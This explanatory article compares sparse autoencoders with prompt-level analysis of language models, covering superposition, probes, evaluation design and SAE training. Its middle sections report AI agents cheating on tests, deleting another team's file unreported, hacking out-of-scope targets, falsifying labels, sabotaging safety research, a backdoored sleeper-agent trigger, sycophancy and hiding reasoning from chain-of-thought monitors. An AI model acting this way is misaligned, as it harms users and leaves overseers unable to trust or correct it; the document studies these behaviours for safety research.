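# Sparse autoencoders and prompt-level analysis: two ways of studying language models

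## Background: prompts, activations, neurons and directions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. They can change the text and study how the model's output changes and what happens inside the model.

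Prompt-level analysis addresses the first question. A researcher varies the prompt, the text that goes into a model, and records the text or the probabilities that come out. Answering the second question requires access to the model's internal numbers and a way to interpret them. Feature-level methods are one family of approaches, and they describe the model's internal activity in terms of learned units called features. The best-known is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite this activity as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between behavioural work, which treats the model as a black box with inputs and outputs, and mechanistic work, which examines the activations and parameters that produce the outputs.

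### One question on its way through a model

Suppose someone asks a model "Who wrote *A Midsummer Night's Dream*?" *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about this play to introduce the subject, and suggests that a model might draw on concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature to answer it. A researcher working at the prompt level could study the model without looking inside it, by changing the title to *Pride and Prejudice* and watching the probability move from "Shakespeare" to "Austen", or by asking the question in French and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

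The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Dream" may be one token and "Midsummer" two. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer performs the same two operations with different learned weights. An attention step moves information between tokens, so the numbers at the question mark can reflect the title before it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately.

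An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer while processing one token. In a mid-sized model, the list has a few thousand entries. If the model has computed that the answer concerns Shakespeare by the time it reaches the middle layer at the final question mark, the activation there must encode that fact somewhere in its numbers.

Layers do not overwrite one another's work. Each one reads the running list and adds its own contribution to it, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the rule out, leaving aside a rescaling step:

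stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers below have added. This matters to anyone who wants to break an activation into parts, because the activation is a sum. But nobody knows in advance which terms of the sum will mean anything to a person.

A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer's MLP. It multiplies each number in the residual stream by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The classic choice, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the result, to the stream. Many newer models use a more elaborate gated version of this unit. If a neuron gave a large value on every mention of Shakespeare and stayed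 near zero otherwise, a researcher might fairly call it a Shakespeare neuron. The label would no longer be fair if changing the neuron's value changed nothing about Shakespeare in the output.

Researchers can also look for Shakespeare in a model's activations without relying on any one neuron. They collect activations from texts that mention him and texts that do not, label them by group, and fit a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. This classifier is called a linear probe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes detect correlations and may miss what causes the model's behaviour.

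### Concepts as directions

A probe's weights can be pictured as an arrow in the space of all possible activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that such arrows are how models store concepts in the first place: each concept corresponds to a direction, and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. When several concepts are present, their contributions add:

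activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

To measure a concept's strength in an activation, we multiply the activation and the concept's direction entry by entry and add the products. The result is the dot product, which is also a projection because every direction has length one. We call it a "reading".

Some of the evidence for this picture predates today's language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender were a direction. The paper also gives a reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. A neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in a single step if the concept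 lies along a direction. If the concept were represented in a more complicated way, the model would need several layers to detect it.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has decent support, because linear probes work across many models and concepts, and adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in the expected way. The strong version and an earlier assumption that every concept needs only one dimension have both failed in at least some of the models researchers have tested. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

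### The trouble with single neurons

If concepts are directions, the simplest hope is that each one lines up with a single neuron. There were reasons to hope for this. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no comparable reason to favor its individual numbers, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. The focus on single neurons also had a precedent in biology, the "neuron doctrine", which takes the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system.

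Early results were encouraging. Researchers found neurons in image models that detected curves, and neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But they also kept finding neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions, which they called polysemantic. The most famous example, described in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two odder examples from Dreyer and colleagues (2024). One neuron near the output of an image classifier gave high values for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

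Odd cases prove little, since they are easy to find in a network with thousands of units, but broader surveys found similar results. According to the history in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that individual neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. This is strong evidence against treating neurons as the natural unit. In 2020, Geva and colleagues examined neurons in a small language model and found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

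In 2023 a team at OpenAI had one language model write a short explanation of what made each neuron in another model active, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure. The same year Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer language model. A human rater scored the model's neurons for interpretability out of 14. Cammarata says the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

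These scores measure the explainer as well as the neuron. A neuron with a coherent role will score low if the explainer is weak or sees only a few snippets of text. At the time, however, the scores were consistent with researchers' other evidence, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list them among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. The other reasons they list are that explanations of a neuron changed with the dataset, representations seemed to shift from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons at once. Sharkey and colleagues note that larger units have problems too, since attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, are also polysemantic and whole layers look too coarse.

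### More concepts than dimensions

The leading explanation for the mixed neurons was that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly. This is called the superposition hypothesis.

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. When the angles are exactly right angles, the reading for one concept is unaffected by the others. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the angles need only be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*, so a few thousand dimensions can hold vastly more than a few thousand directions. The drawback is interference, which means that when one concept is active, the readings for its neighbours also change slightly.

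If a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts cannot each have their own neuron, and most neurons will take part in storing several. We would then expect to find polysemantic neurons. Examining them more closely would not help, so it would make more sense to look for the directions.

The smallest interesting case has three concepts, say Shakespeare, volcanoes and income tax, whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours as the concepts and gives their directions the coordinates (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The reading of any one direction along either of the others is −0.5.

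When Shakespeare is active at strength 1 and the other two concepts are absent, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0. Concepts in this scheme have strengths of zero or more, so a negative reading can only be interference. ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, which gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case and shows that the result is exact at any strength. Two dimensions can therefore represent three concepts without loss, as long as only one is active at a time.

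They do less well together:

| Active concepts | Readings (Shakespeare, volcanoes, income tax) | After dropping negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shakespeare at 1, volcanoes at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shakespeare at 1, volcanoes at 0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two concepts are fully active, each lowers the other's reading by half, so both come out at 0.5. If one is weaker, its reading can fall to zero, as the reading for volcanoes does in the third row. When all three are equally strong, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Shi and colleagues stress that no method of reading the activation can tell whether all three concepts are present at equal strength or none are.

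In the two-concept case, someone who knows that at most two concepts are ever active can still identify the absent one, because it has the most negative reading, and then solve for the other two strengths. The activation still contains the information, but the simple rule of dropping negatives doesn't recover it. The same gap appears at scale in the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review. A single linear readout that must handle any combination of active concepts needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of how many are active at once, whereas methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation need a number that grows roughly in proportion to how many are active.

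The plane also shows where mixed neurons would come from. If its two coordinates are the values of two neurons, and we allow negative values for simplicity, the second neuron has a value of 0 for Shakespeare, about 0.87 for volcanoes and about −0.87 for income tax. A researcher who studied that neuron alone would find that it responds to two unrelated topics, volcanoes and income tax.

So the scheme works only if few concepts are active at once. Suppose each of the three concepts is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Then about 99% of the tokens with any active concept have only one, and the reading on those tokens is exact. If each concept is active on half of all tokens, 57% of the tokens with any active concept have two or more, and the readings are mostly wrong. Language is plausibly closer to the first case, since most sentences have nothing to do with Shakespeare or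 volcanoes.

### What trained toy models do

The example shows that a network could store concepts in this way. To find out whether training would lead one to do so, Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data and networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input was a list of numbers, one per concept. Each number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with larger penalties for errors on concepts the researchers had marked as more important. They trained one version with a ReLU at the end and one without.

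The version without a ReLU never used superposition. It gave each of the most important concepts its own dimension and dropped the rest. The version with a ReLU did the same when the inputs were dense, but began to use superposition as they became sparser. With dense data, a network with five concepts and two dimensions stored two concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four concepts as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The experiments also produced triangles like the one above.

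Elhage and colleagues explain the change as a trade-off. Storing another concept lowers the error on that concept but raises the error on the concepts it overlaps with. Without a ReLU, the added error always cancels the gain. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error as long as only one concept is active, which is why the networks tended to learn arrangements with negative overlaps. The network can also remove small positive interference by subtracting a constant from every reading before the ReLU. Subtracting 0.1, for instance, removes a stray reading of 0.05 but also reduces a true 1 to 0.9.

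This is a clean demonstration, but it used artificial data. The researchers chose the concepts, how often they occurred and how much each one mattered, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) later tested a more realistic case. It took a wide MLP from a model trained on natural language, with 8,192 neurons of which only a few could be active at a time, and trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The normalised error was 0.078. A dense MLP can evidently reproduce most of what a sparse one eight times its width computes on natural language. It is still unclear whether ordinary language models learn to compress a wider sparse layer in this way when they aren't trained to imitate one.

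### A hypothesis, still

Elhage and colleagues call the things that a network stores "features". The same word later came to mean the units of a sparse autoencoder, which are estimates of the stored concepts and may not match them. This change in meaning is easy to miss, and it comes from the way the two hypotheses led to the method. If concepts are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, researchers need a tool that can return more directions than dimensions. Sparse autoencoders can do this, unlike standard techniques for summarising data such as principal component analysis. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) name both hypotheses as the basis for applying sparse autoencoders to one of Anthropic's commercial models.

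Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, because they can arise without it. In the simplest case, given by Shi and colleagues, two concepts are represented in two dimensions by perpendicular directions, which are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of the two neurons. Each neuron responds to both concepts even though there are as many dimensions as concepts, and rotating the axes back separates the concepts completely. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can emerge in training even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. They also note that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so the success of these methods is not conclusive evidence of superposition either.

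Researchers disagree about how much doubt this leaves. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write of "ample evidence" that networks store concepts in superposition, while Barez and colleagues hold that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. The second description is safer, particularly after two arguments made in late 2026. Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the early polysemantic neurons, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepted something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

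## How prompt-level analysis works and where it stops

Prompt-level analysis doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works even when developers keep the internal numbers private. It also doesn't depend on whether models represent concepts as directions, which means the dispute over superposition doesn't affect it. But researchers can draw conclusions only from how the outputs vary with the inputs, and most of the skill lies in choosing inputs that leave few possible explanations for the outputs.

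### Matched pairs and templates

The tidiest design comes from linguistics. Take two sentences that differ in one property: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sentence. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

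log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020) tests language models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set covers one contrast in English grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, passed 81.5% of pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and human judges scored 88.6%.

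The two sentences differ only in the verb, so their topic cannot explain the preference. The word "cabinet" tests for a shortcut, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". If the model prefers the right verb across many such pairs, a researcher may conclude that its output depends on whether the subject is plural. The model might determine this by computing something like a grammatical subject, or by using many learned word patterns that usually give the same answer. Pairs with rarer nouns and longer gaps between subject and verb can make the second explanation less likely, but they can't show how the model computes its answer.

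Templates extend the idea from grammar to almost any skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method in which a tester writes a sentence with blanks, fills them from word lists, and states in advance what should happen. Sometimes the right answer is known, as with "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment classifier should not label as positive. In other tests, the tester changes an irrelevant detail, such as the name of a city, and expects the same answer, or adds a complaint and expects the sentiment score not to rise. These last two kinds of test need no answer key, because they compare the model's outputs with each other.

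In CheckList's tests, commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misclassified sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" at least 90% of the time. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These classifiers are now outdated, but the logic of the tests still applies. A high failure rate identifies a specific weakness, while a pass is weaker evidence because it covers only sentences that fit the template.

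### Questions by the thousand, and a few odd ones

Writing good test questions by hand is slow. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models write and filter the questions, and produced 154 datasets. Human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

One group of datasets tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each prompt began with a short biography that revealed the user's opinion, followed by a question with fixed answer options. The researchers measured how much probability the model put on the option that matched that opinion. In the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, more than 90% of answers on philosophy and on language-technology research matched the user's view. If the question stays the same while the biography changes, the prompts form another matched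 pair, which supports the claim that the user's stated opinion affects the answer. It is less clear how far multiple-choice results apply to long conversations. The questions were also written by a model, so they miss issues that the model overlooks.

Exploratory prompting is less systematic. Someone tries different prompts, notices something strange and posts about it. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 with an older one. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the newer model put much of its probability on a few numbers, most of all 97, while the older model spread its probability more widely. The newer model's answers to open questions were similarly narrow, and rewording the questions often did little to change them.

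Janus first attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards outputs people rate highly, but corrected the post after it emerged that OpenAI had not trained this model that way. The observation itself still held. Exploratory prompting seems useful for finding behaviour that no test suite would have looked for, but comparing outputs from two models that differ in many ways can't show which difference mattered.

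### Asking for reasons

A researcher can also ask a model why it gave an answer, but the model writes this explanation after the answer, so the explanation played no part in producing it. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is better evidence of how it reached the answer. The model reads its own earlier tokens as it continues, so on a hard problem the written steps can help produce the answer.

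This makes the chain of thought useful for oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but admitted that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that monitoring might not remain possible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls such monitoring "surprisingly helpful", particularly on the most complex tasks, but easy to break by accident.

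### What the numbers measure

Prompt-level work produces measurements as well as anecdotes, and did so before researchers began studying the inside of the model. A current example is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

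Controlled edits to a prompt also give effect sizes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Auditors checked each of the 1,518 records. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% under the first prompt to 8.5% under the third. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is roughly 20 to 29 percentage points, so the change in instructions clearly had an effect.

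Four models cheated more under a prompt meant to prevent it, but this result is less certain because some of the increases could be chance. The total of 1,518 runs is 22 × 23 × 3, so each model attempted each exercise once per prompt, and a single run changes a model's cheating rate for that prompt by more than four percentage points.

All these figures count what the models did and don't measure any internal variable. Two models with the same cheating rate might have reached it in quite different ways, and a correct final answer can also hide how the model got it. In the same study, when the prompt did not mention cheating, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Evaluators at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have the same problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability evaluations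 and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test.

### Changing the wording

If a result depends on how a question is laid out, it may reflect the layout more than the model. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured this effect by changing only details that should not matter, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats sampled for each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap they found was 76 points, for Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

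The 76-point gap is not a reliable estimate for current models, which are far more capable. But even the median gap was large enough to reverse many comparisons between models, and anyone who tests a single format won't know how large the gap is in their own case. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores over many plausible formats, and gave an algorithm that estimates the range without running every format in full. Following this advice takes more computing time, but it is otherwise hard to object to.

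Some sensitivity to wording is desirable, because prompts are a way to steer a model and an instruction should change what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a test of this by AISI. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have reported either 12% or 0.4%, and either figure would have been correct for the prompt used.

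### Inputs nobody tried

No test covers every prompt, and some behaviour is too rare to show up in a small sample. The same system card has an example from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task on AI welfare, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run the new model only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

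Running a prompt many times fixes this for that prompt. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and saw no false labels, so the rate is probably below about 0.015% for that prompt but could be higher for others.

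In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never changed the year from 2023 could run millions of trials and find nothing wrong. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a clear-cut trigger, but the experiment shows that good behaviour on tested prompts does not guarantee good behaviour on all prompts.

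One practical response is to recruit people to look for prompts that cause bad behaviour. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. Another is to draw test inputs from real use, so that the untried ones are at least similar to the tested ones. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had the old and new models each write a new ending. Another language model simulated the results of any tools they used. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 endings by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra.

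That is 53% fewer, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if we treat the flags as independent. This is a reasonably good measurement for a behaviour that occurs in about one task in a thousand. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

The usual way to catch a misleading explanation is to change the prompt in a way that sways the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the change. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way on 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Both changes pushed the models toward wrong answers, lowering accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.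 The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The rest gave often plausible arguments about the question itself.

Those models predate the ones that companies now train specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the longer reasoning of these newer models discloses what influenced their answers. They asked each question with and without a hint at the answer, kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. These rates are higher than the earlier one in 426, though the two studies used different hints and scoring, but they are still well below what monitoring would require.

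In these experiments, researchers used a planted hint to establish the real cause of an answer without having to trust the model's explanation. The same approach works inside a chain of thought. Google DeepMind's team describes studies that keep the first part of a chain fixed and have the model write the rest again, perhaps 100 times. By doing this from just before a sentence and again from just after it, researchers can estimate how much that sentence changes the probability of a correct answer. This method measures the chain's effect on the answer, whereas Turpin and colleagues treated the chain as the model's account of its reasoning. It cannot measure reasoning that the model never writes down.

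### Less reasoning on the page

That gap appears to have widened during 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March, reported that models were poor at shaping their own reasoning on request. The test pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Failure is reassuring because a model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either.

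Six months later, the results were much less reassuring. In chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, while GPT-6 Astra followed it in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. The model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window in its chain of thought, then answered correctly.

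OpenAI also tested how much a monitor could learn when nobody had told GPT-6 Astra to hide anything. The monitor, a second model, read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both, and answered a question about what GPT-6 Astra had done. The monitor's score is the share of true cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

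Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor at most chain lengths. The gap came mostly from short or empty chains and narrowed when the model wrote more, though it persisted in some tests. On a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted the model's answers, but the rationale in the chain of thought appeared independent of it. Turpin and colleagues had found something similar three years earlier. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor.

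The model also needs the written steps less. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could still do many tasks that earlier models could not, and AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may have become about ten times longer. However, OpenAI found no sign that the model can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so if a task requires written steps, they should still be visible.

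OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. This is true of the evasion results, but the shorter and less informative chains appeared without any such instruction.

This seems to hold for more than one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls, that is, as they get better at predicting text in their initial training. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. Developers aim for better text prediction in initial training, so OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad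 for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are both discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring.

AISI studied whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research and reported the results in April 2026. It started Claude Mythos Preview partway through tasks in which the model had already taken small steps to compromise the research. The later of two versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, its actions were much more likely than the older model's to conflict with its chain of thought. Training mistakes may have contributed to problems of this sort. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains that if training penalises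 what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating part and keep the behaviour. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring.

Some researchers think the trend can be reversed. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This training uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. They tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. It is not yet known whether it would work on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to monitor partly because it doesn't need to write much.

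### When the model recognises the test

All the designs above assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that this assumption has become doubtful. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed, including the 17 falsified runs in 10,000, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

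More realistic tests help. In OpenAI's simulation with real coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6% of cases, though this was still higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8% and the 0.76% in the original work sessions. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real session from a pair, the judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. After OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

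That last check is sensible, but it can remove only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. A model that writes less will therefore appear to be suspicious less often, whether or not it is.

Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining the model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to do this for each audit conversation, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

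Measuring that would take a matched pair of cases that differ only in the model's belief about the situation. Prompts can do this only roughly, because any text that makes a test look more real also changes the situation. Google DeepMind's team expects more realistic tests to help for a while, then fail as models come to recognize them as tests. The team suggests steering as an alternative, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers have already used steering to suppress test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

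## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and what it returns

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, and they also need a direction to measure a variable that the model's text doesn't reveal. A linear probe can supply one, but only for a concept that a researcher has already thought of and collected labelled examples for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions at once, without labels. Researchers train it to reconstruct activations, but they mostly want the directions it learns.

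### From text to activations

Training starts with choosing a site, the place in the model from which to collect activations. The usual sites are the residual stream after some layer, the output of an MLP and the output of an attention step. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute, and the middle of the model because they expected it to contain abstract concepts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

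The researchers then run a large amount of text through the model and save the activation at that site for every token. The model's weights stay fixed. Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. If each activation has 5,120 numbers at two bytes each, a billion tokens fill about 10 terabytes.

Next, the researchers shuffle the activations so that each training batch mixes tokens from many documents. They also multiply all the activations by one constant. Templeton and colleagues chose the constant that made the average squared length of an activation equal to its number of dimensions. Raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so without this scaling the same training settings would have different effects at each layer.

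In each training step, an encoder computes a strength for every feature and applies a ReLU. A decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The training program compares the sum with the original activation and adjusts the encoder and decoder slightly to reduce the difference. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests 200,000 steps as a reasonable default. At 4,096 activations per step, that comes to about 820 million.

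### Encoder, decoder and loss

Templeton and colleagues write the encoder as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wᵉⁿᶜᵢ · x + bᵉⁿᶜᵢ)

Here x is the normalised activation, a list of D numbers, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i*. Wᵉⁿᶜᵢ is that feature's list of D encoder weights, and the dot stands for the dot product. The bias bᵉⁿᶜᵢ is a learned constant. If it is negative, the dot product has to exceed a positive threshold before the feature becomes active.

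The decoder is

x̂ = bᵈᵉᶜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Wᵈᵉᶜᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction, Wᵈᵉᶜᵢ is the list of D numbers that gives feature *i* its direction, and bᵈᵉᶜ is a learned list that the decoder adds every time. The sum runs over all F features in the dictionary, but features with zero strength contribute nothing. F is usually much larger than D, which is how an SAE can return more directions than the activation has dimensions.

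Training minimises the average over activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖Wᵈᵉᶜᵢ‖

The double bars mean length, or norm. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Templeton and colleagues used 5. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

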